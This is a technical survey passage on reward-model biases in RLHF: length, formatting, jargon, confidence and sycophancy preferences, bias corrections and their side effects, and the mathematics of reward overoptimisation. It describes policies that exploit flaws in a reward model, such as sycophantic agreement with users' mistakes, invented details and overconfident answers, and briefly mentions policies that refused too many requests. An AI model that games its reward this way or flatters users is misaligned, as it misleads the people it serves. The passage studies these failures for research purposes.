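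The edits also changed more than their names suggest. In the published example for length, the longer answer about exercise adds new information, that a session should last at least 30 minutes. In the example for vagueness, the specific answer is a few paragraphs of prose and the vague one is a list of eight headed points. Since the reward models strongly favoured lists, some of their apparent preference for vagueness may be due to the list format. The vagueness questions were about language-processing research, so three of the researchers judged those pairs themselves, knowing what was being tested.

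Three general-purpose models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged the same pairs. The questions in this part contained an opinion, such as that modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. The models chose the sycophantic answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. In recipes like Olmo 3's, where a language model labels some of the preference pairs, those labels could therefore be more sycophantic than human ones.

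### Setting style against correctness

Many reward models scored near 50% on RM-Bench's hard setting, where style and content conflict. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) take this as a sign that the models rely on style instead of meaning.

Chance-level accuracy on the hard setting is weaker evidence of reliance on style than it appears. A reward model that judged only style would get nearly all the hard pairs wrong, because the wrong answer always has the favored style. A score near 50% means that some other factor roughly offsets the effect of style.

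| | Easy (style favours the right answer) | Normal (styles match) | Hard (style favours the wrong answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging style only | near 100% | 50% | near 0% |
| Top-ranked model in the original results | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.8% | 70.1% |

The relative influence of content and style can be roughly estimated from these scores. Let $c$ be the strength of content and $s$ the strength of style, and suppose accuracy is $\sigma(c+s)$ on the easy setting, $\sigma(c)$ on the matched setting and $\sigma(c-s)$ on the hard setting, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. For the older model, the easy and hard scores give $c \approx 0.98$ and $s \approx 1.11$, so style counted for slightly more than content. For the newer one, they give $c \approx 1.64$ and $s \approx 0.79$, so style counted for about half as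 much as content. These values of $c$ imply accuracies of 73% and 84% on the matched setting, close to the actual 75% and 86%. The exact ratio depends on how large a style difference the benchmark's designers chose, but style clearly counted for less relative to content in the newer model.

The weak claim predicts this pattern. The strong claim requires accuracy of about 50% when the styles match, and neither model's accuracy is close to that.

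### Surface clues inside a benchmark

Even a benchmark meant to measure quality can contain surface clues to the right answer. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches for these clues automatically. A language model reads examples and proposes patterns as tests a computer can run, such as "more than 300 words". A statistical check then keeps the patterns that are associated with right or wrong answers both in one part of the data and in a held-out part.

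Surface features predicted whether an answer was right or wrong in at least three of the six subsets of RewardBench 2. In the subset about staying on topic, the odds that an answer was wrong were 6.4 times higher if it had over 300 words, and 6.1 times higher if it had more than three bullet points. In maths, 86% of the answers that opened with "let me help you solve this step by step" were right, compared with about a quarter of answers overall. In safety, when a prompt involved personal information and the response contained a refusal phrase, the response was always right.

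Not all of these clues are spurious in Lamparth and colleagues' sense. Ravuru and Srivastava count any association between a pattern and a label as a spurious correlation, even when the pattern is part of what makes the answer better, as with refusing to reveal someone's private details. The maths phrase is a clearer example of a spurious clue, since it doesn't make a correct solution any better.

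These patterns describe the benchmark's labels, and Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test whether any reward model uses them. However, the benchmark's top scorer, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, did much better on staying on topic and on safety, where the search found 163 and 61 patterns, than on maths, where the search found four, or on precise instructions, where none of 95 candidates passed. Surface clues might be inflating the high scores, but precise instructions may also just be harder, and the search finds more patterns in larger subsets.

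The on-topic result, at least, is hard to explain by a preference for length. Most of the long answers in that test are wrong, so a reward model that scored mainly by length would have failed, and this one got nearly everything right. On general requests, Lamparth and colleagues found that the same model gave slightly higher scores to longer answers.

### How far the scores track quality

Maths problems offer a cleaner test, since a program can check the answer. Lamparth and colleagues drew 64 answers to each of 807 problems from a model with one billion parameters, and had five reward models pick the best. Because the answers all came from one small model, the reward models had less variation in style to rely on than in a typical benchmark.

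An older reward model from 2023 picked a correct answer for 32.8% of the problems. Four recent ones did so for 65.8% to 71.9%, and even the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, was twice as accurate as the older model. The older model also tended to give higher scores to longer answers to the same problem, with a correlation of 0.30 between score and length. For the recent models, the correlation was between −0.02 and 0.03. The claim that reward models measure surface features rather than quality might have been fair for some models in 2023, but it doesn't describe the recent ones tested here.

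On general requests, reward model scores are less strongly linked to answer length than the usual figures suggest. When Lamparth and colleagues pooled the answers to all the requests, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.32 in absolute value across the five reward models. Among answers to the same request, it averaged 0.10. The pooled figure includes differences between requests, which can't affect the policy. For example, questions that call for long answers may also get higher scores overall.

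Length could have a small average effect on reward scores even if it strongly raises them on some requests and strongly lowers them on others. That would not necessarily be a fault, because people want detail in an answer about passports and brevity in a joke.

Stiennon and colleagues tested whether people preferred summaries from their trained policies to human-written ones only because the policies' summaries were longer. Length explained part of the preference, but after correcting for it, people still chose the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time.

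Reward models measure quality to some extent, but surface features also affect their scores. Current models can tell right answers from wrong ones when style gives no help, but they still get about 30% of RM-Bench's pairs wrong when style favours the wrong answer. They also differ from people in how they judge length, jargon and vagueness, by margins that better sampling of annotators would not remove. The amount of harm depends on how the policy is optimised, because during training it can produce far more of a favoured feature than any answer in these tests contained.

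### Annotators, pairs and networks

A reward model can lean on surface features because it copies its annotators too well or because it copies them badly. Let $h$ be the score that would reproduce the annotators' choices exactly. The total error of the reward $r$ then splits in two:

$$r - R = \underbrace{(r - h)}_{\text{model's error}} + \underbrace{(h - R)}_{\text{annotators' bias}}$$

Comparing a reward model's preferences with people's, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, measures only the model's error, and only approximately, because the people they recruited weren't the ones who had labelled the training data. Measuring the annotators' bias requires another standard, such as a checked fact. More labels and a better fit reduce the model's error but not the annotators' bias, so a reward model that predicted human labels perfectly would still have all of its annotators' biases.

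The reward models and the annotators both favoured lists almost nine times out of ten, so the models seem to reproduce the human preference accurately here. Whether that preference is a bias depends on whether lists help readers or only look organised.

A preference for confident answers is easier to call a bias. Lamparth and colleagues cite studies in which annotators marked down answers that admitted uncertainty and were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive ones. Reward models also score the same answer higher when it ends with a statement of higher confidence. Here, reward models seem to accurately reproduce people's mistaken judgments.

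Averaging over many annotators does not remove a bias that they share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this to working conditions. Suppose rested annotators choose a careful answer over a soothing one 60% of the time, and annotators under strain do so 40% of the time. If each group supplies half the labels, the pooled split is 50% and the two answers get equal fitted scores, however many labels are collected. Checking that annotators agree wouldn't reveal the problem either, because people under the same strain may well agree. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data showing that strain shifts preferences this way, and they present it as a hypothesis to test.

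Sometimes annotators don't like a feature, such as jargon, but the answers they choose happen to contain it more often. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. When edits made jargon the only difference, people chose the answer with jargon only 20.9% of the time. A likely explanation is that knowledgeable writers use more jargon and also provide better content, and people were choosing the content. The reward models chose jargon 47.5% of the time, which is much closer to the rate in the training pairs than to people's actual preference. The remedy is a different set of training pairs, in which jargon and good content are not correlated.

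Length is harder to explain in either of these ways. People mostly chose the shorter answer in the edited pairs, and the relationship between length and their choices was about the same in the training pairs. Yet the reward models tended to score the longer answer higher, so this bias may come from the network itself.

Networks trained on the same data differ in the shortcuts they learn. Ravuru and Srivastava trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and then edited out ten surface patterns associated with the labels. The edits shifted BERT's predictions for nine of the patterns and RoBERTa's for six. Removing the pattern most strongly associated with the labels had no reliable effect on either model, though only 27 edited examples were available to test it. A network therefore may not use a surface pattern as a shortcut even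 when the pattern correlates with the labels.

Pretraining probably influences which surface features a reward model relies on. Christian and colleagues traced values in reward models back to the language models they were built on, and Sun and colleagues found something similar for formatting. They made 500 pairs of answers that differed only in whether they had Markdown formatting, then compared them using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal state into many separate features. Most of the features that responded to formatting were in the first few layers. The autoencoder came from the original language model, so the network could already represent formatting before it was trained on any preference pairs. Switching off ten of these features in six reward models raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard setting by an average of 7.3 points, which is direct evidence that the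 features were causing mistakes.

Some reward model preferences seem too strange to have come from annotators. Lamparth and colleagues audited Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B by testing 17 candidate features with edits that kept the length of the answer the same. Ten of the features raised the reward even though a leading language model rated the edited answers as worse. These included invented supporting details, a made-up quotation from a named official, and triple spaces between words. Annotators might be fooled by an invented detail, but it is hard to imagine them preferring triple spaces. However, the quality ratings came from a language model, and language models have their own biases as judges.

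Sorting a bias into one of these categories is still a matter of judgement, because features tend to occur together. Long answers are more likely to contain lists, and lists are more likely to be vague. A reward model that rewards structure will then appear to reward length and vagueness too, even if nothing in the training pairs favours either.

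## Why removing one bias from a reward model can strengthen another

Correcting a reward model's response to one surface feature can change how much the trained policy produces of other surface features, because they occur together. Developers can correct a reward model by adjusting its final score, editing the network's internal state, redesigning the network, or changing the training pairs.

### Ways to correct a reward model

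The simplest correction estimates how much a feature adds to the score and subtracts that amount. Lamparth and colleagues write it as

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where $\phi_i$ is the feature and $g_i$ is its coefficient in a linear regression of the scores on all the listed features. Suppose the regression finds that every 100 tokens add 0.5 to the score when the other features stay the same. A 300-token answer then loses 1.5 points and a 100-token answer loses 0.5. On the answers used for the regression, the corrected score has a length coefficient of exactly zero, and the other coefficients stay as they were.

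A variant by Huang and colleagues subtracts a smooth curve instead of a straight line. According to Lamparth and colleagues, its developers reported an average gain of 2.9 points on RewardBench across 33 reward models. Policies trained with the corrected scores also had length-adjusted win rates about 7 to 9.5 points higher on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers.

Sun and colleagues used a method called SteerRM to switch off formatting features inside the network. At each of the first ten layers, a sparse autoencoder converts the internal state into a long list of feature activations, most of them zero. SteerRM finds the features that respond most strongly and consistently to Markdown, ten in total across these layers, and sets their activations to zero. It then converts each list back into an internal state, which the later layers use to compute the score.

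The 7.3-point average gain on RM-Bench's hard setting came with a loss of 5.1 points on the easy setting, where the correct answer had more formatting, and 1.0 point where both answers had the same style. Overall accuracy rose by less than half a point. A cruder edit, which subtracts the average difference in internal state between formatted and plain answers, overcorrected so much that one Skywork model strongly favoured plain answers. Its accuracy rose from 47% to 82% on the hard setting but fell from 89% to 21% on the easy one, and was only 54% when the styles matched.

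Other methods train the network to represent quality separately from the features that accompany it. ODIN (2024) gives the reward model two outputs and trains one to correlate with length and the other not to. Developers then discard the length output. In the original tests, the remaining output had almost no correlation with length and produced better policies than an ordinary reward model at the same response length. A later reimplementation found no advantage, with 28% wins and 31% losses against the ordinary version, though it used different data and did not match lengths.

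A related method penalises the network for representing responses with a feature differently from responses without it. If the two sets of representations have the same distribution, the score cannot depend on the feature on its own. The method reduced bias in tests on reviews, but one version lost up to 21 points of accuracy on film reviews, possibly because a training run failed. Researchers using these methods have to assume which features cause people's preferences, because the comparisons alone are not enough to identify them.

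Training pairs can supply some of the missing information. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) adds ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in a spurious feature, and labels one response in each pair "preferred" at random. Suppose the policy's implicit reward in DPO is 2 points higher for a padded answer than for an equally good plain one. The loss is 0.13 if the padded answer is labeled preferred and 2.13 if the plain one is, an average of 1.13. The average would be 0.69 if the rewards were equal, so training on the tie shrinks the gap.

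For a simplified policy, Moya and colleagues show that a tied pair of responses pushes the policy in proportion to $\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is the gap between the policy's scores for the two responses. A tie that the policy already scores equally therefore does not change the policy. In experiments that included large language models, selected ties reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ties. Another method adds pairs in which one response was written for a different prompt. It raised a policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 33% to 52% and shortened its answers, but the reward model's score on RewardBench's reasoning section fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

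### How a correction can strengthen another bias

Lamparth and colleagues call the failure *reward bias substitution*: a correction reduces the policy's use of one spurious feature but changes its use of another, with no gain in true reward. Their argument starts from the correlations between features. Language models often hedge and elaborate when they are unsure, so longer answers can be less confident. Length is also linked to sycophancy. Among 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those endorsing the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter, after adjustment for the model and the post. (The models' separate yes-or-no verdicts showed no reliable link with length.)

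Developers estimate the correction on a fixed set of answers, and it may not suit others. For example, one study found that reward rises with length up to roughly 100 tokens and then flattens, so a slope fitted to short answers would penalise long ones too heavily. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a curved reward and found that changing only the average of the test answers moved the estimated coefficient from 1.0 to −1.4. With the negative value, the correction would add reward for the feature whose effect it was meant to remove.

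Training then moves the policy away from those answers. This can strengthen another bias, as a small example using their simplified model shows. Suppose length, confidence and quality are normally distributed across the reference model's answers, each measured in standard deviations, and the score is their sum. Training shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the score, divided by $\beta$.

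Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the correlation between length and confidence is −0.5. Under the original score, confidence rises by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. After developers subtract length from the score, confidence rises by 1. The reward for confidence hasn't changed, but the reward for length no longer partly offsets its effect by favoring longer answers, which tend to hedge.

Correcting for length can also make answers worse than they would be under the original score. If length has a correlation of 0.3 with quality, perhaps because longer answers about passports name more of the required documents, quality rises by 1.3 under the original score but only by 1 under the corrected one. The correction therefore makes the policy more confident while lowering the quality of its answers, even though a regression on the original test answers would show that the length bias is gone.

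### Why a fixed test set cannot detect it

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, meaning a loss of true reward with no change in other spurious features. Their proof uses four reference models with the same test set, reward model and correction. The score is the sum of length, another spurious feature and quality, and the correction subtracts length. Only the correlations in the reference model's answers differ. With $\beta$ set to 1, and 0.1 standing for any small positive correlation, the results are:

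| Length's correlation with other feature | Length's correlation with quality | Change in other feature | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success, but the other feature changes |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Any test-set metric is the same in all four cases because the test answers and their scores are the same. Adding test questions or knowing the true reward of every test answer would not help distinguish the cases.

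Substitution here means any change in another spurious feature, including a decrease like the one in the table. If that feature's correlation with length had the opposite sign, the feature would increase by the same amount and the rest of the proof would still hold. The proof shows that identical test scores can accompany opposite outcomes, but not how often this happens with real models.

Test answers that come from the reference model are an exception. Developers who know $\beta$ can reweight them to estimate what the trained policy will do, but the estimate is unreliable if training favours answers that the reference model rarely gives.

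To check whether correcting one bias has strengthened another, developers can train one policy with the original reward and another with the corrected reward, or use each reward to select the best of N sampled answers. They then compare the answers for true reward and for every spurious feature on their list. This comparison is sufficient almost by definition, because changes in these quantities define the outcomes of a correction. In practice, developers need a measure of quality that does not share the reward model's biases. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with a second, unrelated reference model.

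### A length penalty in practice

To look for substitution in actual training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds and used a KL penalty with $\beta$ = 0.02 in all twelve runs.

They then tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that require free-form answers. For each TriviaQA answer, the policy also gave an estimate of how likely the answer was to be correct.

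| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Right answers abandoned when the user questioned them | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

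The larger penalty shortened answers as intended without reducing MMLU accuracy, but the policy got more trivia questions wrong and stated slightly higher confidence. Training without a penalty caused neither the extra errors nor the higher confidence, so the penalty was responsible. Sycophancy (last row) did not change significantly.

Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution. They reason that the penalty discourages hedging, while reward models favour confident answers. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence of harm. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, but 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Without the rise in confidence, the result would count as overcorrection. They also did not test whether the reward model scored the trained policy's answers higher for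 expressing confidence. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain too, because the 95% interval for final accuracy runs from 29% to 52%.

The strength of the penalty also matters. This reward model has only a slight preference for longer answers, and training without a penalty added 12 tokens. A penalty of 4 was enough to make answers slightly shorter than before training, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were not statistically significant. Clear harm appeared at a penalty of 8, when answers were 22 tokens shorter than before training. The experiment is therefore better evidence of harm from penalising length too heavily than from removing a length bias, although four runs per setting might be too few to detect a smaller effect at 4.

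### Published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published length corrections on five reward models, using best-of-N with 64 answers per request. One of these, Huang and colleagues' curve, reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to all requests were pooled. But best-of-N compares only answers to the same request, and among those the average correlation strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Compared with the original scores, the corrected scores selected slightly worse answers for two reward models, slightly better answers for two, and about equally good answers for one. On maths problems, the correction lowered one reward model's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

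The other correction removes a direction from the network's internal state, which developers estimate by comparing long and short answers to the same request. On general requests, it improved results for four of the five reward models, with win rates of 51.5% to 54.4% against the uncorrected version, but the fifth won only 46.2%. This suggests that a correction is more likely to work if developers estimate it from the same kind of comparison that the optimisation will make. Neither re-test measured confidence or sycophancy, so the failures could be due to overcorrection or substitution.

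Their survey of 30 published corrections found none with enough evidence to establish success by their definition.

| Evidence about the trained or selected policy | Number of works |
|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality improved, but other spurious features were not adequately measured | 12 |
| No separate measurement of the correction's effect on quality | 13 |

For two of the five works with a fall, the evidence comes from the re-tests rather than the original papers. In another, developers balanced the training pairs by length, and the reward model's accuracy on one dataset fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. None of the 30 works measured the trained policy's confidence. The lack of evidence for complete success doesn't show that the corrections failed, and the twelve works with improved quality may well describe useful ones, even if another spurious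 feature changes slightly.

### Larger models and broader corrections

A single experiment on a 3-billion-parameter policy, with one reward model and one set of training prompts, cannot show how common substitution is. Lamparth and colleagues cite a related study that trained three models of roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters using PPO with a length penalty. Quality still declined late in training, and the policies refused too many requests. The study did not compare these refusals with those of a policy trained without the penalty, so the penalty may not have caused them.

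Unlike subtracting a penalty, retraining the reward model could in principle teach it when length is useful, but retraining can have its own side effects. In *Patterning in Practice*, researchers reweighted the training pairs to reduce style bias on RM-Bench, and accuracy on one group of easy safety questions fell by 44 points. They traced the drop to the lower weight on pairs in which people preferred a long, helpful answer to a short refusal. They did not train a policy with the new reward model, so the effect on a policy's answers is unknown.

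Correcting several features together would help. In the simplified model, subtracting both length and confidence from the score leaves only quality, because those are the only spurious features and the score is an exact sum. With a real reward model, coefficients estimated on test answers may be wrong for the policy's answers, and a joint correction can remove useful information that several features share. One method in the survey brought the correlations with three shortcuts close to zero, but its developers did not check whether a trained policy exploited other shortcuts.

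Correcting for a longer list of biases leaves fewer uncorrected, but developers can only list the biases they know about, and few would have thought to include a preference for triple spaces.

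## How optimisation enlarges small errors in the reward

A reward model that gives slightly higher scores to answers with triple spaces does little harm while it only scores existing answers. Training a policy against it can make triple spaces common, because optimisation multiplies the probability of higher-scoring answers. For the KL-penalised objective, a short calculation gives the exact size of this effect.

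### The policy that training aims for

Let $J(\pi)$ be the objective for one prompt. Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward and the KL penalty combine into one sum:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$, gives the *target distribution*:

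$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The policy does not affect $Z$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The objective is therefore highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

The target distribution is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then scaled so that the total is one. If one response scores $\beta$ points higher than another, this multiplies its odds against the other by $e$, about 2.7. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the two coffee jokes with scores of 1.0 and 0.8 are two such steps apart, so the odds become $e^2$, or 7.4 to 1, and joke A gets 88%.

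Suppose that a verbal tic, such as a favourite metaphor, appears in 1% of the reference model's answers, and that the reward model scores answers with the tic 0.5 points higher than answers without it. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of the tic rise by a factor of $e^5$, or 148, from 1:99 to about 1.5:1, so the tic appears in 60% of answers. If the difference in reward is only 0.1 points, the odds rise by a factor of 2.7, and the tic appears in 2.7% of answers.

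| Extra reward for the tic | Predicted preference for the tic in one pair | Share at β = 0.1 | Share at β = 0.05 | Share at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 60% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

A 62% preference is mild, and InstructGPT's labellers disagreed with one another often enough to hide it on any single pair. Starting out rare also does little to stop a tic from spreading. At $\beta = 0.1$, a tic that starts in 1% of answers needs 0.46 points of extra reward to reach half of them, and one that starts a hundred times rarer, in 0.01%, needs only twice as much, 0.92 points.

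Training only approximates the target distribution, because the network is finite and developers eventually stop training it. Some recipes, including Olmo 3's last stage, have no KL penalty. The optimal policy then always gives a highest-scoring response, and how close the trained policy gets to it depends on how long training runs and on the other settings.

### Which behaviours grow

Shapira and colleagues use the target distribution to work out which behaviours training will amplify. Let $g(y)$ measure some behaviour, for example 1 if an answer endorses the user's mistaken belief and 0 if it does not. Their covariance theorem gives the change in the behaviour's average as

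$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)$$

(Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the penalty weight, so their $e^{\beta r}$ is $e^{r/\beta}$ here.) The proof starts from the fact that the average of $g$ over the target distribution equals the average of $g\,e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model, divided by $Z$. Because $Z$ is the reference average of $e^{r/\beta}$, subtracting the reference average of $g$ gives the covariance of $g$ and $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference model, divided by $Z$.

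A behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with the exponential of the reward among the reference model's answers. If the score without the tic is zero, the covariance for the tic is 1.46 and $Z$ is 2.47. Dividing the covariance by $Z$ gives a rise of 59 percentage points, from 1% to 60%.

For a behaviour that an answer either has or lacks, the formula becomes

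$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $p$ is the behaviour's share in the reference model, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ with and without it. A reference model that almost never endorses a certain mistake has a $p$ near zero, which keeps the change small unless the reward gap is large enough to make up for it.

When optimisation is weak (large $\beta$), the change is roughly $\mathrm{Cov}(g, r)/\beta$, so the behaviour becomes more common if answers that have it score higher on average. Under strong optimisation, the top scores matter more than the average. Suppose every answer that agrees with the user scores 1, while 99% of correcting answers score 0 and 1% score 2. Agreement has a much higher average score, and training makes it more common if $\beta$ is above about 0.22. Below that, agreement becomes less common because the few corrections that score 2 gain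 so much probability. In the same way, a few very high-scoring flattering answers could make a policy more flattering even if the reward favours honesty on average. Average scores are therefore a poor guide to how a policy trained with a small $\beta$ will behave.

Best-of-N has its own version of the theorem. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than $y$. Best-of-N returns $y$ only if the other $N-1$ draws all score lower, which multiplies its probability by $N\,U(y)^{N-1}$ (assuming no ties). The change in the behaviour is therefore

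$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(g,\; U^{N-1}\big)$$

Best-of-$N$ sampling picks the highest-scoring of $N$ responses, so it can make no response more than $N$ times as likely. If answers with a verbal tic always outscored the rest, best-of-16 would raise their share from 1% to 15%, whether the margin was 0.1 points or 10, because only the ranking matters.

### From annotators' choices to a reward gap

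The theorem takes the reward as given, but Shapira and colleagues also derive which annotator preferences produce a reward that favours agreement. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, annotators prefer the agreeing answer with some probability $P$. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the average of $\log\big(P/(1-P)\big)$ over all such pairs equals the mean reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting answers, so agreement grows under weak optimisation exactly when this average is positive.

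The reward may not favour agreement even if annotators choose it most of the time. Suppose they prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time on nine pairs in ten, but only 1% of the time on the tenth, where the agreeing answer is dangerous. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward favours correction. If no set of scores can reproduce the annotators' choices, the reward favours agreement only when the average log-odds exceed zero by a margin that depends on how badly the scores fit. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote a prompt judges the answers, since that person may share the mistake, but they have not tested this.

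They then measured the gap in practice. For trivia questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply, they sampled 64 answers with an instruction to agree with the user and 64 with an instruction to correct the user. Three open reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

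Next, they split the prompts by the sign of this gap and applied best-of-N to answers from a separate SFT model. As $N$ grew, agreement with the user's mistake became more common on prompts with a positive gap and less common on the others, as predicted. A PPO-trained version of the same model was also more sycophantic than the SFT version. The size of the gap is less certain than its effect, because the two sets of answers came from different instructions and the reward models may have responded partly to an encouraging tone. All three reward models also predate the Skywork models that do best on current benchmarks.

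One remedy that follows from the mathematics is to subtract a penalty of $\beta \log(m_1/m_0)$ from the score of every agreeing answer when the penalty is positive. For the tic, the penalty is exactly the 0.5 points of unearned reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies no more sycophantic than the reference model, the resulting policy is the closest to the ordinary target distribution. But the penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, because a policy trained against an imperfect one may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

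### When more reward makes answers worse

*Overoptimisation* is continuing to train after increases in the proxy reward stop bringing increases in the true reward. Lambert contrasts it with overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but poorly on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimised policy may also score well on new prompts, but the score comes from a reward model that measures the wrong thing.

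The pattern can appear with only three answers, as in this example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). The answers have true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference model gives them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times a spurious score. The spurious score is 1 for the third answer and 0 for the others, so the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

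| | Best answer | Middle answer | Worst answer | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| β = 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, most of the gain in reward comes from replacing the middle answer with the best one, and quality improves. Once the middle answer has nearly gone, reward can rise further only if the worst answer becomes more common. Testing the reward on the reference model's answers would give little warning of this, because reward and quality are positively correlated there and the worst answer is very rare.

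Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this in 2022. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward followed two simple curves:

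$$\text{best-of-}N:\;\; d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning}:\;\; d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy reward model and the method. For best-of-N, the true reward peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers fitted this curve to data for up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$, so the true reward began to decline later. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

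Random error in the proxy reward does not explain a decline in true reward. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, selecting for a high proxy score still raises true reward by one point for every two points of proxy. For true reward to fall, the errors must get worse as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps.

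In their experiments, the true reward at a given distance from the starting policy was about the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty worked much like stopping training earlier. They caution that this may depend on their settings. Another remedy is to collect new labels on the policy's current answers and retrain the reward model. If the constants stayed the same, splitting the distance $d$ into $k$ such rounds would add $b\,d \log k$ to the final true reward.

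These curves don't measure annotators' bias, because the labels define the true reward. Lambert describes an earlier experiment in which Bai and colleagues split human preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the reward model used for training no longer carried over to the other one. Even this check would miss a bias present in both halves.

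### Later measurements

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and related methods. The reinforcement learning curve fitted their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

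More preference data delays overoptimisation, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that training may use. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, the data cannot support further gains. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra divergence.

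They tested this using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Over that range the data grow 500-fold, while $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by 40%. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak true reward. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. They selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training policies, so reinforcement learning might behave differently.

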